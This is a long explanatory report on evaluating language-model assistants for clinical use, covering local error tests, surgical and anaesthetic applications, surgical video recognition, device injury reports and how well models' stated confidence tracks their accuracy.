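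The comparison with human authors is more encouraging. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary-care records, clinicians found 11 errors in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. But they rated the AI's summary higher in only 25 of 70 cases. At Stony Brook University, reviewers preferred a model's discharge summary to the original for 95% of 60 long hospital stays and found fewer omissions in it, according to UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases*. Both kinds of summary contained errors, with no significant difference in potential harm.

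### Running a local test

Published results help a hospital decide which products to consider, but it still has to test the product it plans to use, on its own records and with its own settings. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how a team in Taiwan built a nursing-handover assistant and found that the model sometimes invented an average body temperature. Stricter instructions and review by nurses did not reduce the risk enough, so the team stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values instead. The model seemed more reliable at summarising radiology and examination reports. Because the team had separate results for each function, it could keep the other functions when it removed the unsafe one.

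A sensible test has two sets of cases. The first is a run of consecutive patients from the ward that will use the assistant, including those with messy or incomplete charts. This set gives the error rate for the hazard calculation. The second set contains cases that involve hazards from the log, such as patients whose chart mentions apixaban only in a scanned letter. The hospital should report the results from this set separately, because the cases were deliberately chosen to be difficult.

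The first set has to be fairly large. If reviewers find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still be about 3%, since the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of cases. At that rate, a hospital that sends 50,000 discharge letters a year would send about 1,500 with a serious error. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a serious error.

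Clinicians should write down what each answer must contain before they see the assistant's output. Otherwise they will tend to check the statements in front of them and miss omissions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) uses this method for discharge summaries. Clinicians list the key facts for each patient, and the test measures how many appear in the summary. For a patient on apixaban, the list would include the drug, the date it stopped and the date to restart it.

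At least two clinicians should then judge each output independently, with a third to settle disagreements. They need the full chart and a definition of a serious error. To rate the general quality of a summary, they could use the PDSQI-9, a form for model-written summaries that *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) tested on real records. The hospital should also mix in documents its own staff wrote for the same patients, without telling the judges who wrote which, to get a human error rate for comparison.

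This takes a lot of clinicians' time, so a hospital may want a language model to do some of the judging. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* has several models vote on whether each key fact is present, and checks the results against the majority view of seven physicians. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a similar jury to rate the harm in medical answers. Models may miss the same errors, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. Before relying on such a jury, the hospital should find out what share of the serious errors it catches. Overall agreement is not enough, for the same reason that 97% was weak support for the Epic detector.

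The hospital also needs to run the same cases more than once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same chart can produce a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next. Bodanki and colleagues looked at 385 instances in which clinicians had regenerated a summary, and the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of them, according to Yesil Science. Some may have differed because staff had added notes in between. A local test can avoid that problem by keeping the chart unchanged between runs.

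A Mount Sinai study gave unsafe instructions to 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. It repeated the questions in groups of ten runs under matched conditions. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that all ten answers fell into the same category in 80.4% of the groups. Some of the remaining groups included both safe and harmful answers.

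If an assistant gives a dangerous answer to a particular question one time in ten, there is a 90% chance that a single run won't show it. Ten runs have a 65% chance of showing it at least once, and thirty runs have a 96% chance. Judging thirty runs of every case would be expensive, so the hospital could do this only for cases where a mistake could kill someone.

Repeated runs cannot replace more patients, because results for the same case tend to resemble each other. In NOHARM, the correlation between them was between 0.5 and 0.85. At a correlation of 0.7, ten runs on each of 30 cases give only about as much information about the overall error rate as 41 separate cases, even though the judges have to read 300 answers.

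The pattern of errors across runs can also suggest how to fix them. If an assistant omits the apixaban every time for the same few patients, the software probably isn't reading the documents that mention it, and the supplier may be able to fix that. If it omits the drug once in ten runs for many different patients, there may be no single fault to fix, and copying the drug list directly from the prescribing system would be safer.

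## Testing assistants on surgical and anaesthetic work

None of NOHARM's cases came from surgery, and it tests written advice, which a doctor has time to reread. An anaesthetist whose patient is getting no oxygen has only minutes before brain damage begins. Many steps in an operation also can't be fully undone. A surgeon who cuts the wrong duct may be able to repair it, but the patient will still be worse off.

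A surgeon can't scroll through an answer or open a citation while operating, because her gloves are sterile and her eyes are on the wound. She hears the answer from the assistant or from a colleague reading it aloud, so she can't look back at a figure she doubts. The patient is usually under general anaesthesia and can't correct errors in the record. In the Annie case, the false diabetes entry came to light when a nurse talked to the patient.

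The operating room also makes some errors easier to notice, because several trained people are watching the same patient and monitors show blood pressure and oxygen continuously. The effect of a wrong dose may be obvious within a minute, but the drug is already in the bloodstream by then.

Clinicians usually have more time to check an assistant's advice before and after an operation than during it. A surgeon planning next week's list can ask a pharmacist, and a junior doctor writing a discharge letter can open the chart. A hospital should therefore test the advice for each stage separately, since good results in planning are weak evidence of how an assistant will perform in a crisis.

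### What hospitals use and what is still a prototype

Before an operation, surgical teams can use the same tools as other clinicians to summarise charts and answer questions. Tools that give advice specific to surgery, such as which antibiotic to give, are mostly still being tested.

At least one language-model assistant is in regular use during operations. At the Priorov orthopaedic centre in Moscow, a voice assistant from the technology group T1 takes the team through the surgical safety checklist, asks follow-up questions and saves the answers in the hospital's records. Surgeons in four operating rooms had performed more than 1,300 operations with it by mid-2026, according to Mail.ru's *Голосовой ИИ-агент от ИТ-холдинга Т1 работает в четырех операционных ЦИТО*. The hospital plans to extend it to 22 rooms.

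Staff often used to fill in the form from memory after the operation, so recording the answers as people speak should be an improvement. But the evidence Mail.ru cites for fewer complications and deaths comes from a 2009 study of surgical checklists in general. That study doesn't show whether the voice assistant adds to the benefit or how often it records a wrong answer.

In early 2026, the Belgian company Mantyx demonstrated a more ambitious assistant, still a prototype. This voice-controlled "AI co-pilot" for robotic surgery opens scans on request and follows the stage of the operation to choose relevant images. Yeni Akit's *Ameliyathanede yapay zeka devrimi! Cerrahların yeni sağ kolu artık bir ses uzağında* reports that it does not make medical decisions and that wider use depends on further validation and certification. Sabah's *Belçika’da bir ilk* (2026) reports that its developer Pieter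 De Backer also described it as an assistant that does not replace the surgeon. An assistant that only fetches images can still cause harm, for instance by opening an old scan that looks like the current one.

News reports about AI in the operating room often don't make clear which technology was used. National Health Executive's *Trust pioneers voice recognition technology to enhance surgical patient safety* describes a pilot in Stockport, and TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* describes an operation in London in May 2026. Voice recognition and surgical guidance can both work without a language model, so a hospital shouldn't count either report as evidence for using one.

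Other uses exist only in research. *Evaluation of Large Language Models to Detect Team Mental Model Misalignments* (Dias, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could detect when a heart surgeon, an anaesthetist and the person running the heart-lung machine misunderstood one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 short scripts, and experts rejected four as unrealistic and one because they disagreed with its label. Claude and GPT-4o both correctly identified which of the remaining 19 scripts contained a misunderstanding. But Claude correctly rated the severity of only three of the nine misunderstandings, and GPT-4o five, so an alarm based on severity would often have gone off at the wrong time or not at all.

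Scripts written by a model are probably easier to classify than real speech, in which people mumble, interrupt and leave things unsaid. The same concern applies to *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, in which Lee, Simon and colleagues tested the free version of GPT-5 on drug interactions in anaesthesia. Their 40 cases came from OpenEvidence, another AI product, although an anaesthesiologist reviewed them.

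After an operation, the assistant's main output is a draft of the operative report, the surgeon's record of what happened. Oracle (2026) announced in June that it would offer its US customers software from Theator that drafts the report from surgical video for the surgeon to sign. Oracle cites research in which reports written from memory were only 72.8% accurate, but gives no comparable figure for Theator's reports. Oath Surgical, which owns three surgical centres in Portland, also generates operative notes automatically. Its chief executive told Fierce Medtech that surgeons "quickly review the note, approve it, and move on" (*'AI-native' outpatient surgery startup Oath Surgical inks Nvidia partnership*). The next surgeon may rely on the report, and a quick review is a weak check on its accuracy.

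Assistants can do well at routine written advice. In a study by Nagesh and colleagues, four models wrote care instructions for patients recovering from a knee replacement. Consultant360 reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both received perfect scores for medical accuracy. The result is weak evidence about unusual cases, because these instructions are similar for most patients and many examples have been published.

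### Choosing antibiotics for an operation

To prevent infection, patients often receive an antibiotic shortly before the first cut. The choice of drug depends on the operation and the patient's allergies, and a long operation may require another dose. Andrews and colleagues (2026) gave a language model instructions based on public guidelines and tested it on 20 simulated cases. Local clinicians judged the answers.

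The model got every dose right but the timing right in only 70% of cases, according to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site. Two cases (10%) carried a clinically significant risk. The errors included leaving out cover for anaerobic bacteria, which are common in the bowel, and failing to recommend another dose during long operations.

The sample is too small for a hospital to rely on the exact rates. With two risky cases in 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The true rate of dosing errors could be as high as about 15%, even though the sample contained none.

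Only 45% of the model's citations were accurate, which undermines the usual advice to check the source. A clinician who follows a wrong citation wastes time and may not check the next one. The summary doesn't name the model, so newer ones may do better. An assistant also needs to do better than the antibiotic table that most hospitals already have, approved by their own specialists. A timer in the anaesthetic record could prompt the second antibiotic dose without a language model.

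### Advice during an emergency

*Summary of "Benchmarking Large Language Model Performance in Perioperative Crisis Responses"* (Cohen, 2026) describes a March 2026 study in *Anesthesia & Analgesia*, in which Hurley and colleagues tested 22 language models on seven emergencies. Each model received a written case and had to identify the emergency, list the urgent steps and plan for what might happen next. Three of the researchers marked the answers using a scoring sheet for each emergency and deducted points for harmful advice. Their marks largely agreed.

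The models generally scored higher on emergencies that also occur outside anaesthesia. They did best on two forms of cardiac arrest: asystole, in which the heart's electrical activity stops, and pulseless ventricular tachycardia, in which the heart beats too fast to pump blood. They did worse on airway fire, in which oxygen feeds a fire in the patient's throat or breathing tube, and on local anaesthetic toxicity, in which a numbing drug enters the bloodstream and can stop the heart.

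This is likely because models have far more text to learn from about ordinary cardiac arrest. Anaesthetists regularly practise managing cardiac arrest but may never see an airway fire, so they would probably want the most help with the emergencies on which the models are weakest.

Familiar advice can also be wrong for a rare emergency. American guidance on local anaesthetic toxicity recommends much smaller doses of adrenaline than are standard in cardiac arrest. If a model suggested the standard dose, the anaesthetist might recognise it from training and give it without hesitation.

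OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest and Meta's Llama 3.2 lowest. Both date from 2024, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model now. The top score also doesn't show that o1-preview's advice was safe to follow, since the points for several correct steps may outweigh those deducted for one lethal instruction. A hospital running a similar test should list every harmful instruction separately.

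The cases came from the Stanford Emergency Manual, a set of checklists for operating rooms, so a perfect answer would do little more than match the manual. A more useful test would give one team the assistant and another the printed manual in a simulated emergency, and compare how quickly each team started the right treatment and how many harmful steps each took. This would include the time spent asking the assistant questions, which a written benchmark does not measure.

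### Surgeons who withdrew their approval

Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery*, measured both errors in language models' answers and surgeons' failure to notice errors, which is harder to study. Senior heart surgeons wrote 15 detailed scenarios, each with an open question and a reference answer. Five language models answered the questions, and a separate group of senior surgeons rated the answers on ten aspects of quality without knowing which model had written them.

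The models scored 0.920 out of 1 for understanding the scenario but only 0.507 for patient safety, the lowest reported score, and 0.549 for avoiding hallucinations, the second lowest. An answer can therefore show a good grasp of the case and still recommend something unsafe, and that grasp may make a surgeon less suspicious.

After the first round of ratings, the surgeons saw the reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of all ratings from approval to disapproval and 2.59% the other way. On the five most heavily weighted aspects, they withdrew approval in 10.16% of ratings.

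This measures over-acceptance because the model's answer stayed the same between the rounds and only the surgeon's information changed. A surgeon who approved an answer and then rejected it after seeing the reference had probably missed a flaw she could recognise. If the surgeons had only been making random slips, they would probably have changed their verdicts in both directions at closer to equal rates.

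Surgeons may have made some of the changes out of deference to the reference answer. Heart surgeons can reasonably disagree about treatment, and one who sees the panel's preferred plan may mark down a sound alternative. The study can't fully separate these cases from those in which surgeons had missed an error.

The 7.57% is also a share of all ratings, including those of good answers, but a hospital needs the share of flaws that surgeons missed for its hazard calculation. Suppose surgeons gave 1,000 ratings, and 300 were disapprovals in the first round. If they then withdrew approval in 76 and granted it in 26, there would be 350 disapprovals at the end. They would have missed 76 of those 350 at first, or 22%. If only 100 of the first-round ratings were disapprovals, with the same changes, there would be 150 at the end, and the surgeons would have missed about half of them.

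The models tested are now old. The best was o1, with a median score of 0.896, followed by o3-mini-high, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model adapted for medicine, came last with 0.521. Current models would probably score higher, but surgeons might not catch a larger share of the errors that remain. The surgeons in this study were senior and were explicitly judging the answers, so tired or junior doctors in the middle of an operation could well accept wrong answers more often.

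### Models that read surgical video

An assistant that follows an operation on video has to recognise what is in the picture. Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI*, tested a basic part of this task, naming the instruments in view. The researchers, from Chicago Booth, the Surgical Data Science Collective and Children's National Hospital, used 67,634 frames from 66 operations in which neurosurgeons reached the base of the skull through the nose. People without clinical experience labelled the frames after brief instruction, and reviewers corrected fewer than 10% of them.

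A model's answer counted as correct only if it named every instrument in the frame and no others. The researchers compared the models' results with those of a trivial method that gives the most common answer for every frame. They also tested the models on public videos of gallbladder surgery, which involve six instruments instead of 31.

| System | Brain surgery, frames fully correct | Gallbladder surgery, frames fully correct |
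|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer every time | 13.4% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, no surgical training | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, no surgical training | 14.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | Not tested | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Not tested | 69.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained on surgical frames | 51.1% | 83.0% |
| YOLOv12-m, a small image model trained on surgical frames | 54.7% | 81.4% |

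Qwen was the best of 19 open-weight models on the brain operations but barely beat the trivial method. YOLOv12-m was the most accurate system on those operations, though it has only about a thousandth as many parameters as Gemma. The scoring is strict, since a model that finds both instruments in a frame but adds a third gets no credit for that frame. Even so, the trained systems got almost half of the brain-surgery frames at least partly wrong.

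Extra training helped mainly with operations the model had already seen. When the researchers trained more of Gemma's parameters, it reached 98.6% on the training operations but stayed below 40% on new ones. Some instruments hardly appeared in the training set. One trained version of Gemma had seen a suction microdebrider, a tool that cuts and removes tissue, in only 94 training frames, and it missed the tool in all 497 test frames that contained one.

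Skobelev and colleagues conclude that surgical AI needs more specialised data and that larger general models will not be enough. They have strong evidence for specialised training but weaker evidence against larger models. They could not send the private brain-surgery videos to commercial developers, so they tested the leading commercial models only on public videos of gallbladder surgery. Gemini did ten times as well as untrained Gemma on these videos, although Gemini's developers may have included them in its training data. Some of the researchers also have an interest in the conclusion through the Surgical Data Science Collective, which collects surgical data.

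Earlier work was more favourable to general models. *Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery* found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro reliably detected instruments in 30 videos of gallbladder and appendix operations, but were weaker at grading disease. These operations are common and use a small set of instruments, which may explain why the results were much better than those for brain surgery.

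A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. For example, the question "What is the grasper holding?" reveals that a grasper is in view. *SurgCheck* (2026) compares models' answers to ordinary questions and to versions with fewer such hints. Without extra training for the test, EndoChat, a model for surgical images, answered 18.2% of the ordinary questions correctly and 16.4% of the versions with fewer hints. The drop is small, but both scores are poor. In *SurgXBench*, Cheng and Zhao (2026) examined which parts of the image influenced models' answers and found that surgical models often relied on weak cues from the surroundings instead of clinically meaningful evidence.

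Medical training does not guarantee better performance either. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, scored 6.4% on the brain-surgery frames, compared with 9.8% for ordinary Gemma. On the crisis benchmark, medically adapted models also did worse than the general models they came from. A hospital should ask the supplier which part of the product identifies instruments and anatomy, and request results from operations and hospitals that were not in the training data.

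In Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room*, Neeraj Mainkar of the Surgical Data Science Collective says he expects AI to support the surgeon with planning, documentation and review, while the surgeon remains "the accountable decision-maker". His colleague Daniel Donoho, a neurosurgeon, supports letting AI make suggestions during operations if researchers first show that this helps and hospitals monitor the effects. Given the present results, using AI to draft a report from video for later review is much safer than using it to tell a surgeon where to cut.

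### Injury reports about AI-assisted navigation

The best-known reports of AI harming surgical patients concern the TruDi Navigation System, which is not a language model. It shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system to identify anatomy and calculate a path between two points. Reuters' February 2026 investigation of the device is available from Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

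In the three years or so before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These reports describe at least 10 injuries between late 2021 and November 2025, including a leak of the fluid around the brain, a puncture of the base of the skull and two strokes after damage to a major artery. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were.

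Both stroke patients are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection. Reuters could not independently verify the patients' claims.

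The reports don't prove that the AI caused the injuries. They may be incomplete, several can describe the same event, and surgeons sometimes injure arteries during sinus surgery without any navigation system. The yearly number of reports rose roughly ninefold, but the number of operations is missing, so surgeons may simply have used the device more often, with no change in the rate per operation. Publicity about AI could also have made people more likely to report problems.

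The rise is still large enough to justify an investigation, ideally one that compares the instrument's displayed position with its true position in each operation. Broader counts are even less informative about AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, of which at least 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. None of these figures can serve as an error rate for a language-model assistant.

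### Predicting a complication after a brain haemorrhage

After an aneurysm bursts and bleeds around the brain, doctors seal it with a clip or a coil. Some patients then lose the blood supply to part of the brain, usually between 3 and 14 days after the bleed. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 Thinking could predict this complication from the records of 216 patients at a Turkish hospital. The model and two intensive care specialists each assessed every patient three times, using data from day 1, then data up to day 3, then data up to day 5.

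Ay and colleagues counted a false reassurance whenever a patient rated as low risk went on to develop the complication. Of the 60 patients who developed it, the model rated 7 as low risk using the day 1 data, 3 using the day 3 data and 2 using the day 5 data. One specialist rated between 7 and 9 of them as low risk, depending on the day, and the other between 10 and 14.

The model made fewer of these errors because it rated fewer patients as low risk, whether or not they developed the complication. Among the 141 patients who clearly did not develop it, the model rated about 31% as low risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists. Under the model's ratings, roughly 32 more of these patients in each round might have had extra scans or monitoring. A system that rated everyone as high risk would give no false reassurances, but it would be useless for deciding whom to watch.

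A fairer comparison uses the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the complication has a higher predicted risk than one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored between 0.703 and 0.747, and the specialists between 0.712 and 0.764. SEBES, a simple score for brain swelling on the first scan, reached 0.716, and the model was not significantly better at any stage.

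Extra caution may still be worthwhile, because the complication is serious and treatable, and missing it may harm a patient far more than an unnecessary scan would. But the hospital could get the same effect by asking its specialists to lower their threshold for monitoring. The specialists worked from recorded data and could not examine the patients, so the study may understate how well they do at the bedside. The study also left out patients who died before day 5, who were among the sickest.

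The model also gave a confidence level for each prediction, which averaged about 74% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong. Predictions with a confidence of at least 75% were wrong less often than the rest, but about a quarter of them were still incorrect. A doctor who used the percentage to decide which patients to reassess would therefore have missed many of the errors.

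## Checking whether the assistant's confidence can be trusted

In the brain haemorrhage study, GPT-5.5 Thinking reported almost the same confidence whether its prediction was right or wrong. Confidence like this can do harm if a doctor relies on it instead of checking the answer. If confidence did track accuracy, clinicians could spend their limited checking time on the doubtful answers, and the assistant could decline to answer when it was likely to be wrong. A hospital can find out whether its assistant's confidence tracks accuracy by recording that confidence during the local error test.

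### Why models sound sure when they are wrong

The guidelines, textbooks and discharge letters in a model's initial training text rarely contain the words "I don't know". The model learns the usual wording of dosing instructions from thousands of examples, but the dose of a particular drug may appear only once in that text.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces errors even if every training document is true. Models learn spelling well because it follows recurring patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays. Models probably have the same problem with the doses of rarely used drugs.

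Later training should reduce these errors, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model gets for admitting it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

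*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would pick the model that guesses.

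Human ratings can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so training rewards sounding sure.

Researchers disagree about how much better scoring would help. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model can avoid errors by declining to answer. That is true, but such a model is useful only if it still answers most questions. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises the commercial objection that users want a confident answer to everything and that working out when to decline takes extra computing. It accepts that the extra computing is worthwhile in some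 domains. Surgery is surely one of them, so a hospital can reasonably ask a supplier for an assistant that declines more often than a consumer chatbot does.

### Three signals of confidence

The sign of confidence that clinicians see most often is the assistant's wording. For example, "Stop the drug two days before surgery" sounds surer than "the timing may depend on kidney function". Wording is hard to score, and a firm tone may reflect the style of the training text more than the chance that the answer is right.

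Another signal is the percentage a model gives when asked how confident it is. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so "95%" may not come from any calculation of the odds.

Internal measures come from the software and don't rely on the model's description of itself. One of them is token probability, the probability that the network assigned to each piece of text it produced. On a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of the letter "B". For a longer answer, *CalibraRL* (2026), which describes a method for training models to abstain, uses the average over all the tokens:

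**confidence = (probability of token 1 + … + probability of token T) / T**

An average token probability can hide one doubtful word. Suppose a model writes a 200-token discharge letter and assigns a probability of 0.98 to every token except the dose, which gets 0.30. The average is still about 0.98. A token's probability can also be low for harmless reasons, for example when the model could equally well have written "twice daily" or "two times a day".

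Agreement is another internal measure. The software sends the model the same question several times and counts how often the answers match. This works with any model, but it multiplies the cost and usually takes longer, which matters in an emergency.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If an assistant gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

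Most assistants give answers at many levels of confidence. To get a single figure, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error:

**calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|**

The vertical bars mean the sign doesn't matter, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel out underconfidence in another. The example has only one group, and the calibration error is 0.15.

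The Brier score works on individual answers. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

**Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²**

The Brier score is the average squared difference between an assistant's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If an assistant states 95% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, its score is 0.1825. Each right answer contributes 0.0025 to the average and each wrong one contributes 0.9025, so confident errors raise the score heavily. If the assistant had stated 80% every time, it would have scored 0.16.

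An assistant that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. A hospital therefore also needs the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Even a calibrated assistant whose confidence varies can be unsafe. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant gives 950 answers at 98% confidence and 50 at 60%. It will get 20 of the 50 doubtful answers wrong, and a clinician who checks those 50 will find many errors with little work. But it will also get 19 (2%) of the confident answers wrong, which is nearly half of all its errors. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm the errors could do. Nineteen wrong statements about blood thinners before spinal injections would be far more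 serious than 19 misspelt addresses, and would make the assistant unsafe.

### Tests of stated percentages and token probabilities

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

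| Model | Correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident, and a hospital that chose by accuracy alone would have missed this. Calibration varied even more by specialty than by model. The average calibration error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A model can therefore be well calibrated overall and still give misleading confidence percentages in a particular department.

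The best models may be better calibrated than the table suggests. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would still appear to have an error of about 0.02 by chance, or more if its answers fall into several groups. The instructions were also confusing because they asked the model to rate its "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant certain.

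Boie and colleagues incorrectly interpret a calibration error of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong answer in ten. An assistant that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time has the same calibration error but makes no confident errors. A hospital should count confident errors directly.

Token probabilities predicted correct answers better than stated confidence did in a test of nine models from 2024. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, used 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing examination. The models' typical stated confidence ranged from 90% to 100%. GPT-3.5 typically stated 100%, although it got only about 60% of the questions right.

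GPT-4o, the most accurate model, had an area under the curve of 0.70 for the stated percentage and 0.87 for the token probability. Phi-3-Mini, the least accurate, had 0.51 and 0.71. The stated percentage was therefore only moderately useful for GPT-4o and almost useless for Phi-3-Mini.

Both signals look weaker when judged by their Brier scores. GPT-4o scored 0.10 with its stated percentages and 0.09 with token probabilities. It was right 89% of the time, so it would have scored about 0.10 by saying "89%" every time. Token probabilities were good at separating safer answers from riskier ones, but most were close to 100%, so a hospital shouldn't treat them as the actual chance that an answer is right.

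These results may not carry over to newer models. The test required each model to answer immediately with a letter. A model that reasons at length first may have settled on an answer by the time it writes the letter, which would push that letter's probability close to 100% whether or not the reasoning was sound. Some suppliers also don't provide token probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini.

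### The 88.4% figure

In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) report that 88.4% of the most serious errors in their study came with high confidence. They had GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer 2,000 simulated patients' questions about radiology reports, with and without details such as the patient's age and insurance. Each model rated its own confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of them.

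The models made 146 errors of the worst grade, meaning clinically significant misinformation, and rated their confidence at 8 or higher for 129 of them (88%). The study's abstract reports 131 worst-grade errors, which doesn't match its breakdown by model. GPT-4o mini made 113 of the 146 errors, so the overall percentage mostly reflects one small, old model.

The models gave high confidence ratings to nearly all their answers, so the figure doesn't show that they were especially confident when they were wrong. GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of at least 8 to about 99% of all its answers and to 94% of its worst errors. Its ratings were therefore almost no help in identifying those errors.

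Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were more useful. It gave a confidence below 8 to only about 3% of its answers, but those included 10 of its 26 worst errors. A hospital that reviewed only those answers would have caught these 10 errors and missed the other 16, though 26 errors are too few for a reliable estimate. Still, the comparison shows why a hospital should always ask how often the assistant is confident when it is right, because without that number a figure like 88.4% can't show whether the confidence ratings are useful.

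### When repeated answers agree on the same mistake

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question works best for catching random errors. If the model invents a dose, it may invent a different one next time, and the mismatch reveals the error. But a model that misunderstands the question will often make the same mistake every time, so the comparison will miss it.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions in which the familiar answer is wrong. In one, a patient on a blood thinner might seem to have bleeding in the brain, but the question states that the patient was born without a brain. In another, about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

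Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. The researchers ran each question 15 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. All the top models were overconfident by this measure. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 got 8 wrong in at least 11 of the 15 runs.

Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to make models fail, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary cases. The models also date from 2024. The weakness in agreement will probably persist in newer models, though, because it doesn't depend on how often a model is wrong.

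### Advice that sounds firmer than the guideline

An answer can be correct and still convey too much certainty. Guideline panels grade the strength of their recommendations, and a weak recommendation usually means the evidence is poor or the choice depends on the patient's preferences. If a guideline suggests considering a repeat examination and the assistant writes that the patient must have one, the doctor may not realise there is a choice.

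Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, using 59 statements from four European bowel guidelines. They wrote a short case for each statement and gave it to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Three specialists judged whether the advice matched the guideline and whether its wording suited the strength of the recommendation and of the evidence behind it.

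The advice matched the guideline in 54 of 59 cases (91.5%), but the wording was appropriate in only 44 (74.6%). It was appropriate for 5 of 15 weak recommendations, compared with 38 of 44 strong ones. Most of these answers would have passed a test that checked only the content.

A simple instruction may fix this. When the researchers told the model to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to word its answer accordingly, the wording was appropriate in 56 of 59 cases. A supplier could build that instruction into the product so that clinicians don't have to remember it. However, the result comes from one answer per case, and each case closely followed a guideline statement. Real questions often involve several guidelines or none, so the hospital should check whether the instruction also works on its own cases.

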